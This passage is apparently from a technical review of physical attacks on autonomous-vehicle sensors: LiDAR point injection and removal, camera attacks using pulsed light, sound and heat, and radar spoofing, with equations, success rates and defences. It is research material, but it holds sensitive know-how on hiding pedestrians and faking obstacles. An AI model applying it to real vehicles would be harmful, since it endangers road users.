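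*P*(*x*) = *x* + (*δ*rand + *δ*inner + *δ*inter) × *g*(*x*), with *x* ∈ *C*ₙ

Here *g*(*x*) = *x* / ‖*x*‖ is the direction of the beam, so an error can only move a point nearer or farther along it. The inner-frame error *δ*inner is drawn separately for each point from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The inter-frame error *δ*inter has a standard deviation of 35 cm and is the same for every point in the pattern. The term *δ*rand accounts for defences that randomise the sensor's timing and is zero for the VLP-16. For example, a point meant for 10 metres with errors of +0.10 and −0.35 metres ends up at 9.75 metres. *C*ₙ is a random selection of *n* points from the chosen pattern *C*, used because some sensors reject most false echoes.

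Unlike the set that Cao and colleagues defined in 2019, the formula does not allow false points between the beams. It also replaces a cruder error model from *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion*, which let points drift sideways and upwards and moved them forwards by a metre on average. That model made the attack look weaker than it was, because detectors generally reported fewer ghost cars with it than with the measured errors.

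Earlier authors estimated that a real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points over 15 degrees. An attacker limited to 200 points over eight degrees had to find a pattern that exploited a weakness in the detector. With the improved equipment, an attacker targeting a VLP-16 no longer needs such a pattern, because they can reproduce the returns from a whole car.

### Protections in newer sensors

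The same study covers nine LiDARs, three of them older Velodyne models and six released between 2019 and 2021. For seven of the nine, Sato and colleagues report how many points they could inject and how many genuine points they could remove without synchronisation.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
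| OS1-32 | Random timing, fires 32 lasers at once | 28 | 28 |
| Helios 5515 | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | About 206,000 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The injection figures are not directly comparable across sensors because the researchers synchronised the attack only on the two Velodyne sensors. On the other five, they could only fire at random and count whatever appeared. They could choose the pattern only on the VLP-16.

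Simultaneous firing was enough to prevent this on the VLP-32c. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all of the sensor's receivers, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. On the VLS-128, they appeared in groups of eight. Manufacturers introduced simultaneous firing for other reasons, and it does not reduce the number of false points.

Timing randomisation varies when each laser fires, so a false echo appears at an unpredictable distance. On the Helios the resulting error has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and on the Horizon it can reach 45 metres in either direction.

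Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a recognisable signature. The XT32 sends a pair of pulses and apparently accepts an echo only if the interval between them matches, though the manufacturer has not published the details. An attacker still injected 113 random false points, about two per cent of those attempted.

The OS1-32 uses a less common wavelength, and the researchers could not buy a powerful enough laser at that wavelength. Its result of 28 points therefore reflects how hard the equipment was to obtain in 2023, and is only weak evidence of how strong the sensor's random timing is. The L515 has a range of only nine metres, so it is not really suited to road use.

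Sato and colleagues tested whether these protections help a detector by applying their injection formula to road scenes with a ghost car at 15 distances from zero to 14 metres. Of the five detectors they used, some group the points into small blocks, one works on the points directly, and one does both. They also compared five existing versions of one design, PointPillars, each trained on a different dataset.

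Without protection, the attack succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of scenes, depending on the detector. Averaged over the sensors with random timing, success fell to between 16 and 34 per cent for detectors trained on KITTI, a widely used set of German road recordings. PointPillars trained on Apollo's data detected the ghost in 10 per cent of cases, but the same design trained on the nuScenes dataset still detected it every time. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as ten randomly chosen points, which helps with distant or partly hidden cars but also makes it easy to spoof.

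The paper recommends as much randomness as possible, but its own results do not clearly support this. PointPillars trained on KITTI detected the ghost in 2 per cent of scenes with the modest randomness of the Helios, and in 60 per cent with the Pixell, whose errors can reach 191 metres. The success criterion may partly explain this, because it counted any detected object that overlapped the ghost's intended position, even slightly.

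Fingerprinting gave almost no protection against ghost cars. Reducing the pattern to 100 random points, roughly the number the XT32 let through, lowered the attack's success rate by only three per cent on average. The protection became substantial only when about ten points remained.

### Removal without synchronisation

Hiding an object needs much less control than making a fake one appear. The synchronised removal attack of 2023 moved an object's points closer than the sensor's minimum distance, where the sensor discards them. The attack requires predictable timing, so it failed on the newer LiDARs. The XT32 has no minimum distance, so the attack would fail on it even with predictable timing.

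Sato and colleagues therefore sent pulses faster than the sensor fires, an attack they call high-frequency removal. No matter how the LiDAR varies its timing, at least one false pulse arrives while it is waiting for an echo. If this pulse is stronger than the genuine echo, the sensor records it instead and places the point at a random distance. A car's outline then breaks up into scattered points. The attacker does not need to know the sensor's scan pattern.

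The model of removal is correspondingly simple:

*P*(*x*) = *ξ* × *g*(*x*) with probability *p*ⱼ, and *P*(*x*) = *x* otherwise

The probability *p*ⱼ depends on the horizontal angle *j*. The researchers measured it for each sensor, and on the VLP-16 it was close to one in the middle of the attacked window and fell towards the edges. The new distance *ξ* is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and *c* / (2*f*), where *f* is the rate of the attacker's pulses. The upper limit is *c* / (2*f*) because the next pulse always arrives within 1/*f*. For the synchronised attack, *ξ* is zero. If the new distance is below the sensor's minimum or above its maximum, the point vanishes. That is probably why the short-range L515 lost 206,000 points but reported only 321 false ones.

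In a test with real vehicles, Apollo's detector failed to report five parked cars for more than ten seconds. Random timing on the Helios reduced the success of removal attacks by 35 per cent on average compared with the VLP-16. Fingerprinting reduced it by 63 per cent, because an attacker who affects only about 100 points leaves most of a nearby car's points intact. Models trained on nuScenes were among the hardest to hide real objects from, although they accepted almost any ghost object.

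The researchers also ran Apollo in a driving simulator at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. When removal began 18 metres or more before the car, the vehicle hit it in all ten trials with each of the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios. When removal began at ten metres, the vehicle hit the car in one of 30 trials across these three sensors. With the XT32, there were no collisions at any distance, although the attack still fooled the detector in up to 32 per cent of test scenes.

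### Too much control and too few points

Earlier threat models overstated how much control attackers have over the points they inject and understated how many points they can inject. Researchers had generalised to all LiDARs from the only tested sensor on which chosen-pattern injection worked. Several software defences assume that an attacker cannot produce a complete car, but an attacker can do so on the VLP-16.

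A threat model for a current vehicle should therefore treat the two abilities separately. For a sensor with random timing, the set **A** from the previous section should contain thousands of points at random distances and the loss of nearly everything within a certain angle, but no points arranged in the shape of a car. For a VLP-16, it should also contain car shapes. The study left out some important sensors, including all LiDARs with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres and those that Waymo builds for its own robotaxis.

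### A target moving at 60 km/h

Until 2025, the fastest target in a published physical test was a vehicle at 5 km/h, attacked from no more than ten metres. In their moving-vehicle study, published in February 2025, Sato and colleagues used an automatic tracking system to keep a laser on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away. A person drove the car along a straight, flat private road, and the attackers knew the height of its LiDAR. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane, ten metres from their equipment.

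The first removal test used a Horizon, a newer LiDAR with random timing. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in 96 per cent of scans at 20 to 30 metres and in all scans beyond that. Without an attack, it found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres. By the paper's estimate, braking from 60 km/h takes 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so the attack kept working until the car was nearly too close to stop. Higher speed did not make the attack less successful.

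A second test concerned pulse fingerprinting, which had looked so effective in the earlier study. The researchers argue that a false pulse gets through if it happens to fall within the timing error that the sensor tolerates. With a tolerance *T*α and a gap *T*A between the attacker's pulses, the chance of success for each point in the ideal case is

*p* = min(1, *T*α / *T*A)

The attacker can raise this chance by sending pulses more densely while the sensor scans the target, which requires knowing roughly when the scan occurs but not the timing of each pulse. In stationary tests, this attack removed 96 per cent of the points on the XT32 and all of them on the AT128, a mass-produced car LiDAR, within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The older method had never removed more than about 20 per cent. Outdoors, the attack removed so many of the XT32's points on a real car 12 metres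 away that Apollo's detector missed the car in 98 per cent of scans over 15 seconds. The protection did limit the width of the attack, as removal on the XT32 fell to 38 per cent when the window was 60 degrees wide.

In the AT128 driving trials, the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack, which weakens the results. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in every scan beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in half of scans under attack and 51 per cent without, so the trials show no measurable effect at that distance. The attack had a clear effect between 30 and 40 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian in 87 per cent of scans under attack and 47 per cent without.

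The researchers tested injection on the older VLP-32c by creating a ghost wall. At 60 km/h, the wall had an average of 1,016 points at 20 to 30 metres, compared with almost 10,000 in the stationary tests. Those points spanned 10.4 degrees, or about 4.5 metres at a distance of 25 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A wall also suits this sensor because it matters little if its points come in pairs at the same distance.

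Hallyburton and Pajic still describe external spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, which is compatible with the 2025 experiments. The experiments show that a well-equipped team can do it on a straight road, but bends and hills would also require vertical tracking, which the system did not have. In the same study, the researchers attacked a small self-driving vehicle at low speed; the section on complete driving systems discusses the results. The group's journal article, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers the detection of such attacks. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found in *D-SLAMSpoof* that laser injection can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, both in cities and indoors. They detect the attack by comparing the LiDAR's position estimate with data from the inertial sensors.

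### Rain and radio interference

All the laser measurements so far took place in dry conditions. Capraru and colleagues use a simple formula for the light that returns in rain from an object at distance *z*:

*P*(*z*) = (*ρ* / *z*²) × exp(−2 × 0.01 × *R*^0.6 × *z*)

Here *ρ* is the object's reflectivity and *R* is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. At 30 mm per hour and 30 metres, the exponential factor is about 0.01, so only about one per cent of the dry-weather signal comes back. Wet roads weaken the signal further by reflecting light away from the sensor. In field measurements cited in the paper, a water film of half a millimetre halved the range of a VLP-16.

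Rain weakens an attacker's light less than a genuine echo because the attacker's light crosses it only once. On the same assumptions, about ten per cent of the attacker's light arrives. Capraru and colleagues note this relative advantage, but their formula for the attacker keeps the round-trip exponent. The distances they derive for receiving the victim's signal, which are never below six metres, may therefore be too short.

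Rain also lowers the number of points an attacker needs. In their analysis, a car 13 metres ahead returns about 100 points in rain of 10 mm per hour and about 50 at 40 mm per hour, so a fake object with few points stands out less. Ten to 20 well-placed points were enough to create confident false detections. These figures come from modelling and simulation and assume that the attacker can place points precisely, so they are most relevant to sensors with predictable timing.

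LiDAR can also be attacked with electromagnetic interference instead of lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) directs this interference at the sensor's electronics. (*PLA-LiDAR*, which has a similar name, uses only lasers.) *PhantomLiDAR* reports that the interference can affect the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, even in LiDARs that have passed strict tests for electromagnetic compatibility. A set **A** built only from laser recordings would omit these effects, and a filter that blocks foreign light may not prevent them.

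### What stronger protection costs

Random timing requires no extra laser power and does not shorten the sensor's range, which is why Sato and colleagues recommend it for every new LiDAR. Stronger fingerprints are harder to achieve because eye-safety limits cap the total light per measurement, so each pulse in a fingerprint of *N* pulses gets only 1/*N* of the power. The range then falls to roughly 1/√*N* of its single-pulse value. With four pulses instead of one, a LiDAR with a range of 200 metres would reach only about 100.

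Manufacturers developed both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing one another. Unlike a stray pulse from another car, an attacker adapts to the protection, which is partly why the attack on the XT32 and the AT128 succeeded. As a further measure, the moving-vehicle study suggests looking for the scatter of random points that high-frequency removal leaves behind. A vehicle that detects this scatter could slow down, but it would still be unable to identify what is in front of it.

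### Rebuilding a jammed scan

In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (April 2026), Yoshida, Sato and colleagues try to recover the missing objects from data that a LiDAR normally throws away. For each direction, the sensor records how the strength of the incoming light changes over time (the full waveform) and keeps only a peak. In a jammed scan the peak usually belongs to the attacker, but the weaker genuine echo is often still in the waveform.

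To separate the two, the method exploits simultaneous firing. The attacker's beam reaches all the receivers that are listening at that moment, so the same false pulses appear in each of their waveforms. Genuine echoes differ because the beams hit different objects or different parts of one. A neural network called PULSAR-Net compares the waveforms and marks the false pulses. If *Ã* is the attacked waveform and *M* is the mask, with a value of one where the network has found a false pulse and zero elsewhere, the cleaned waveform is

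*Â* = *Ã* ⊙ (1 − *M*)

where ⊙ multiplies the values one by one. The LiDAR then takes the highest remaining peak as the distance.

Hardly anyone has recorded waveforms under attack, so the researchers trained the network on artificial ones. They calculated the waveforms that would have produced existing road scans and added false pulses with slightly irregular timing. On 100 test scenes from nuScenes, with five lasers firing at once, the network restored 86 per cent of the points to within half a metre of their true distance. Without it, about three per cent were that accurate. A much simpler method, subtracting the average of the waveforms, restored 38 per cent. When the lasers fired one at a time, the network restored 68 per cent.

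The paper describes detection afterwards as almost as good as without an attack, which is true of one detector and less so of others. Detectors are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. On nuScenes, the detector PointPillars recovered from zero to as much as 65.5, compared with 69.9 without jamming. Another detector, PV-RCNN, tested on KITTI, reached only about 56, compared with 75 originally.

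For a physical test, Yoshida and colleagues worked with a manufacturer on a LiDAR that outputs its waveforms and fires 96 lasers at once. Their best detector recovered 92 per cent of the vehicles that jamming had erased from stationary scenes, and 73 per cent in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h. The researchers could not repeat the drives exactly without the attack, so it is unknown how many of the vehicles missed while driving the detector would have missed without jamming.

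The network processed almost 32 scans per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, while driving software typically needs ten to 20. A car's computer also has other work to do, so the authors suggest running the network only when a separate detector reports jamming. Performance also depends on the training data, and a version trained on KITTI restored only 59 per cent of the points in nuScenes scenes. The physical results come from one sensor and seven short sequences, all with high-frequency jamming, so they do not show how well the method would work against a synchronised attacker who adds a single plausible echo in each direction.

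## Modelling interference with cameras and radar

A false LiDAR echo can only move a point along a beam or erase it. Attacks on cameras and radars have different limits, which follow from how each sensor turns a signal into a measurement. What an attacker can do to a camera depends heavily on when each part of the picture collects light, and what they can do to a radar depends on how closely they can imitate its waves.

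### Why pulsed light appears as stripes

A pixel collects light for a short time, the exposure, and reports the total. Let *b* be the light that the scene sends to the pixel per millisecond and *a*(*t*) the attacker's light at time *t*. If the exposure starts at *t*₀ and lasts for *T*, the reading is roughly

*I* = *k* × ∫ [*b* + *a*(*t*)] d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₀ + *T*

where *k* is the pixel's sensitivity. The reading stops rising when the pixel is full. The attacker's light can only add to the total, so any darkening has to come from later processing.

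Most cameras start exposing the rows of a picture one after another (a rolling shutter), so *t*₀ is different for each row. Suppose a picture has 1,000 rows that start 20 microseconds apart, and each row collects light for one millisecond. A very short flash reaches only the 50 rows that are collecting light at that moment. They come out brighter than the other 950, so the picture shows a bright horizontal band covering five per cent of its height. Repeated flashes produce several bands.

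With an exposure of ten milliseconds, the same flash would reach 500 rows and the band would fill half the picture. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) lists long exposures among the limits of such attacks because they leave the attacker less control. The attacker can also produce only stripes, in a few translucent colours. The set **A** for this camera therefore contains striped pictures but not the arbitrary pixel changes that research on digital images often assumes.

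The stripes also have to stay in place. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that they drift across a sign when the light's flicker does not match the camera's shutter frequency. The software may then read the sign differently from one frame to the next, but the attack misleads the vehicle only if the same wrong reading lasts for enough consecutive frames.

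In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used laser light to lay a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the camera's image, which could make recognition software mistake red for green or green for red. The attack worked against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away, in consecutive frames. The paper infers that a self-driving car might run a red light or make an emergency stop, but misreading the colour is a success only at the component level.

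### Cameras that merge several exposures

A street at night can contain deep shadow and glaring headlights, which is more contrast than one exposure can capture. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). This works only if the light stays the same across the exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) describes an attack that uses pulsed light to violate this assumption.

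The paper cites exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds as representative of some commercial sensors. If a surface sends two units of light per millisecond to a camera with these exposures, the readings are 1.6, 12.5 and 100. Dividing each reading by its exposure time gives two units per millisecond, so the three agree. If a flash adds 100 units of light during the middle exposure only, that reading rises to 112.5, and the surface appears nine times as bright as it does in the other two exposures.

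In the paper's model, the extra light in exposure *b* of frame *k* is proportional to

*Q*(*k*, *b*) = *E* × ∫ *p*(*t*) d*t*, over the time of that exposure

Here *b* numbers the exposures, *E* is the strength of the attacker's light at the camera, and *p*(*t*) is the pulse pattern, which varies between zero and one. *E* falls with the square of the distance. If *X*(*k*, *b*) is the undisturbed reading and *H* the merging process, the attack changes the picture from *H*({*X*(*k*, *b*)}) to *H*({*X*(*k*, *b*) + *Q*(*k*, *b*)}). The attacker needs *Q* to differ enough between exposures but does not have to hit a particular one, so they don't need to know the exposure times or synchronise exactly.

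Manufacturers rarely publish *H*, and Domeke and colleagues could observe only the finished picture. The picture could plausibly darken because the software discards an overexposed long reading and uses the short ones, which contain almost nothing from the dark parts of the scene.

The eight cameras tested reacted very differently. With the light two metres away in a dim room, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light of the same measured strength. So were about a third of the frames from a Wyze security camera, but several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures. The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, but in none of the 20 trials with steady or randomly timed light.

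The darkening is less dramatic than the percentages make it sound. Steady light had raised the median brightness of the Wyze picture from 11.2 to 68.2, so a frame as dim as the undisturbed room would count as more than 80 per cent darker. Merging exposures cannot explain all of the darkening, because a camera that does not merge them also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30 per cent of frames, though it rarely lost 80 per cent.

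In simulation, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and stayed below about eight per cent in daylight.

The test on a car used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software openpilot. The car was parked with the light three metres in front of it. In 23 of 100 frames, the part of the image showing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, but a pedestrian became brighter and stood out more from the background. Openpilot's screen normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when something was in the way, but under attack it showed neither. The researchers did not examine the software's internal state and do not claim that detection, planning or control failed.

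They also tried a defence that leaves out any exposure whose brightness is inconsistent with the reference. In simulated night scenes, it caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. However, they corrupted only the longest of three exposures. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than the 33 milliseconds available to a camera running at 30 frames per second.

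### Sound and image stabilisation

An attacker can also blur a camera's picture with sound instead of light. Some cameras have a stabiliser, which uses a gyroscope to sense shaking and moves the lens or image sensor to compensate. The gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, which sound at a suitable frequency can disturb even when the camera is still. The stabiliser then compensates for movement that didn't happen, which blurs the picture.

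For a small false rotation, the length of the smear in pixels is approximately

*s* = *F* × *ω* × *T*

where *F* is the focal length in pixels, *ω* is the false rotation rate in radians per second and *T* is the exposure time. With *F* = 1,000, *ω* = 0.5 and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, the smear is ten pixels long. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away spans only about 17 pixels in the same picture, so this much blur could well hide them from a detector. The attacker needs to know which frequencies disturb the gyroscope, and can influence the smear but not paint a chosen object. A camera without a stabiliser does not have this weakness.

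### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation from warm objects, which helps a vehicle find pedestrians in darkness or fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three ways a heat source can mislead these cameras. People nearby cannot see the radiation. The attacker needs no access to the camera or the detection software, but does need to know how the camera processes its images, which they can learn from manuals or a similar camera.

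One weakness lies in how the camera converts raw measurements into a picture with 256 brightness levels. It normally limits how much contrast the most common temperatures receive, so that details elsewhere remain visible. In scenes with very varied temperatures this limit may have no effect, and the conversion becomes a simple stretch:

*I*(out) = *α* × (*I*(in) − *I*(min)) / (*I*(max) − *I*(min)) × 255

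*I*(min) and *I*(max) are the lowest and highest raw values in the picture, and *α* was 0.83 for one of the cameras. If the raw values run from 2,000 to 4,000, a pedestrian with a raw value of 3,500 has a brightness of 159. If a heat source raises the maximum to 12,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 32, though the pedestrian is as warm as before. The pedestrian's position doesn't affect the result, because the formula applies to the whole picture.

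In the tests, a pedestrian crossed five to 12 metres in front of three cameras, with a heat source five metres away. Without the heat source, three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time. With it, they missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the cameras. On the third camera, the best result at night was 46 per cent at five metres and 26 per cent at 12 metres. In a driving test at 40 km/h that began 50 metres from the heat source, the detectors missed a pedestrian standing beside it in 93 to 100 per cent of images from the same two cameras and 43 to 78 per cent from the third.

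These rates are for favourable conditions. The researchers set one camera for the night test so that the simple stretch would occur. In a dataset of real driving scenes, 19 per cent of images would trigger the stretch at one typical setting and 32 per cent at a higher one.

Calibration offers another opening. Every few minutes, the cameras estimate a correction for each pixel from a moving average:

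*I*(*t*) = *ω* × *I*(new) + (1 − *ω*) × *I*(*t* − 1)

In this formula, *ω* is the weight of the newest image, about 0.2 for one camera. If a hot shape is in view during calibration, the correction includes it and continues to subtract it after the vehicle has driven away. This leaves a dark figure in the picture until the next calibration. On a car driving 500 metres at 40 km/h, the detectors reported a false pedestrian in at least 92, 84 and 55 per cent of images from the three cameras. However, the attacker had to place the heat source close to the camera, half a metre away for two of them and three metres for the third.

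The remaining weakness is in the lens, where reflections produce a second image of the heat source on the opposite side of the picture. If the optical centre is at (*x*ₒ, *y*ₒ) and the source at (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ), the reflection appears at (2*x*ₒ − *x*ₛ, 2*y*ₒ − *y*ₛ). The reflection keeps the source's shape, so a human-shaped source can produce a ghost pedestrian. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested this in motion only at 2.5 km/h and within 2.5 metres, and the three detectors reported the ghost in 76, 28 and 24 per cent of images.

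They also propose changes to the image processing. In their tests, one change reduced the loss in detection performance caused by the contrast attack from 50 to 4 per cent.

### An attacker who touches the lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes another attack, which requires physical access to the camera. A transparent cover with engraved scratches changes how far away objects appear in the camera's image. The researchers calculated the scratch pattern from recorded road scenes and mounted acrylic and glass covers on stationary cameras while a car drove towards them. They had no LiDAR to measure the true distance, so they used the estimate from an uncovered camera as the reference. The results therefore show how much the cover changed the estimate, not how far the estimate was from the true distance.

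A perspective-shift attack, which makes objects appear displaced by putting material over a LiDAR or camera, belongs in the same category. A sheet that bends light by two degrees would make an object 30 metres away appear about one metre to the side. The attacker has to touch the vehicle only once and need not aim afterwards, but cannot adapt the effect to the traffic. A threat model should list this attacker separately from one who attacks from the roadside.

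### How a radar measures distance, speed and direction

Engineers call each of a radar's frequency sweeps a chirp, and the radar sends chirps in series. If the frequency rises at a rate *S* (the slope) and the object is at a distance *d*, the difference in frequency between the echo and the outgoing signal is

*f* = *S* × 2*d* / *c*

At a slope of 50 megahertz per microsecond, a car 30 metres away returns its echo after 0.2 microseconds, when the echo's frequency differs from that of the transmitted signal by 10 megahertz. An attacker can forge this distance by delaying the false signal or shifting its frequency, and at this slope a shift of one megahertz moves an object by three metres. The false signal must have almost the same slope as the genuine one.

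To measure speed, the radar compares the phase of the echo, its position within the wave cycle, from one chirp to the next:

*φ* = 4π × *v* × *T* / *λ*

Here *v* is the object's speed relative to the radar, *T* is now the time between chirps and *λ* is the wavelength, about 3.9 millimetres at 77 gigahertz. If chirps are 20 microseconds apart, an object with a relative speed of ten metres per second moves 0.2 millimetres between them, which changes the phase by about 37 degrees. An attacker can add their own phase change but has to know the chirp interval and the relative speed of the two vehicles.

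The forged speed also has to match the change in the forged distance. A false car that approaches at ten metres per second has to be one metre closer after a tenth of a second, or the tracking software may reject it. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) used a single transmitter to falsify both at once, so that the false object moved as a vehicle could.

Direction comes from several receiving antennas side by side. A wave that arrives at an angle *θ* reaches one antenna slightly later than its neighbour, which produces a phase difference of

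*ψ* = 2π × *q* × sin *θ* / *λ*

where *q* is the distance between the antennas. A signal from one transmitter arrives from the direction of that transmitter, whatever its delay and frequency. The simplest solution for an attacker is to stand where the false object should appear. *Who is in Control?* (2020) used several stationary attackers at the roadside, and *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports a method for placing several false objects at chosen angles.

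### What a radar attacker has to find out

Early radar attacks relied on considerable prior knowledge. The attackers in *Who is in Control?* know the radar's slope, number of chirps and timing beforehand, but nothing about the perception software. In the terms used for LiDAR, they have white-box knowledge of the sensor and black-box knowledge of the perception model.

Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, estimate the radar's characteristics by listening to it. Once they know the slope and the time between chirps, they also have to predict when the next series will start. If the attacker is at a distance *d*ₐ and wants a false object at *d*ₛ, the transmission has to begin

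*t* = (2*d*ₛ − *d*ₐ) / *c*

after the radar starts its chirp. For an attacker 60 metres away and a false object at 20 metres, *t* is −67 nanoseconds, so the attacker has to transmit before the radar does. An error in this prediction turns directly into an error in distance, with 20 nanoseconds corresponding to three metres.

In simulations of 77-gigahertz radars, more than 90 per cent of the attacked frames contained a false object near the intended place. For a simulated short-range radar, 90 per cent of the successful attacks were within 1.09 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended velocity. The average distance error was much larger, at 4.29 metres, because a few attempts missed widely.

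*MadRadar* can also hide a real object. Many radars report an object only if its echo is clearly stronger than the average of its surroundings. Suppose the surroundings have an average strength of 1 and the threshold is five times that average. A car with an echo of 20 is well above the threshold of 5, so the radar reports it. If the attacker adds 6 to the car's echo and to everything around it, the echo rises to 26 but the threshold rises to 35, and the radar no longer reports the car. Adding a false object elsewhere at the same time makes the car seem to move.

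In the simulations, hiding worked much better for cars more than about 25 metres away, where the attacker's signal became as strong as the echo. As with LiDAR in rain, the attacker benefits because their signal travels only one way, while the radar's must travel to the car and back.

The road tests are weaker evidence because the researchers built both the attacking device and the victim radar themselves, rather than attacking a commercial radar, and ran them at 1.5 gigahertz instead of 77. In 90 per cent of trials, the spoofed distance was within 9.67 metres and the spoofed speed within 1.80 metres per second of the intended values. In one test, the attacker's car was pulling away at about 47 km/h from the victim's car, which was driving at 16 km/h, but the victim radar reported a car coming towards it.

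Random timing is only a partial defence. When Hunt and colleagues slightly varied the start of each series, they could no longer place a false object accurately, but they could still hide the real car by spreading the interfering signal over about 1,000 metres of apparent distance. LiDARs with random timing have the same weakness.

*mmSpoof*, a 2023 attack that returns the radar's own signal with a changed frequency, provides better evidence on range. According to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), it worked against commercial automotive radars in dynamic environments at more than 100 metres. All of these radar experiments date from before 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the newest radars would resist.

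### The sensors compared

The table grades precision on a scale from Zhang and colleagues. Low means the attacker cannot control the error, medium means they can aim for a particular error but with considerable uncertainty, and high means they can control the error precisely and reliably. The grades are judgements based on the experiments described so far.

| Sensor and method | What the attacker controls | Precision | Range in tests | What the attacker must know | Moving vehicle |
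|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR, laser pulses | Distance of false points; loss of points within an angle | Medium to high on the VLP-16, low with random timing | Up to about 110 m | Scan pattern for chosen points, not for removal | Yes, up to 60 km/h |
| Camera with rolling shutter, *Rolling Colors* | Colour and position of stripes | Medium | More than 40 m | Timing of the rows and frames | Yes |
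| Camera that merges exposures, Domeke and colleagues | Extra light in some exposures | Low | 2 to 8 m | That the camera merges exposures | No, parked car |
| Thermal camera, contrast, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Brightness of the whole scene relative to the heat source | Medium | Up to 50 m | How the camera adjusts contrast | Yes, 40 km/h |
| Thermal camera, calibration, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Shape and position of a lasting mark | Medium | 0.5 to 3 m | Approximate time of calibration | Yes, 40 km/h after exposure |
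| Camera with scratched cover, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* | Change in estimated distance | Medium | Contact | How scratches affect depth estimates | No, only the observed car moved |
| Radar, Hunt and colleagues | Distance and speed of false objects; hiding of real ones | Medium | False objects at 60 to 200 m | Own position and speed relative to the victim; signal estimated by listening | Yes, but with a 1.5 GHz prototype |

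## How false LiDAR data become ghost or missing objects

When Cao and colleagues added recorded false points to road scans in 2019, Apollo detected no ghost objects. The attack worked only after they chose points to exploit Apollo's neural network. On at least some sensors, attackers can now inject thousands of points instead of a few dozen, so it is less clear whether they still need to exploit the detector.

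### Unaltered recordings

Cao and colleagues digitally added the false points to scans from roads in Sunnyvale, California. They first replayed their own traces and those of Shin and colleagues (2017) unchanged, then placed their own traces at 100 different angles around the vehicle. Finally, they generated 100 random patterns, each with 160 points four to six metres away. Apollo reported no ghost in any of these tests, even though 160 points was far more than the 60 the equipment could reliably produce.

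The result does not hold for every version of Apollo. A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* repeated the test on three detectors with traces from improved equipment. Unaltered traces worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other two, possibly because Apollo discards so much information when it sorts the points into a grid.

### Searching for points that Apollo accepts

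Cao and colleagues then searched the set **A** for the false points that Apollo was most likely to report as an obstacle. They looked for the rotation *θ*, shift *τ* and height factor *s* in the matrix described earlier that gave the lowest loss, a score that falls as Apollo comes closer to reporting an obstacle.

They built the loss from the two scores to which Apollo applies its thresholds. A cell's probability of belonging to an obstacle, the "objectness" *o*, has to exceed 0.5. The confidence of the detection in each cell, the "positiveness" *p*, has to average more than 0.1 over a cluster. The loss combines the two scores:

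*L* = Σ (1 − *o* × *p*) × *G*

The sum runs over all cells, and *G* is a bell-shaped weight that peaks where the ghost is supposed to appear. A cell with *o* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.3 contributes 0.94 times its weight. If better-placed points raise the scores to 0.8 and 0.7, the contribution falls to 0.44 times the weight.

The loss only approximates Apollo's rule. A cell with *o* = 0.45 and *p* = 0.9 has a fairly low loss of about 0.6, but Apollo discards it because its objectness is below 0.5. A cell with *o* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.15 has a higher loss of 0.91, yet a cluster of such cells would pass both thresholds. A lower loss therefore makes a ghost more likely but does not guarantee one.

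Gradient descent, the usual way to minimise a loss, repeatedly makes the small change that would reduce the loss fastest. This requires a loss that varies smoothly, but a point that crosses from one cell to the next changes both cells abruptly. Cao and colleagues therefore moved the values in the grid and divided each value among the nearest cells. If a value moves 30 per cent of the way to the next cell, that cell receives 30 per cent of it and the original cell keeps 70 per cent.

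Even so, the search often stalled because the loss, plotted against rotation and shift, is nearly flat overall but covered in small bumps. The search gets stuck in the nearest dip if its steps are small, and if they are large it follows the slope of whichever bump it lands on, which is a poor guide to where the good solutions are.

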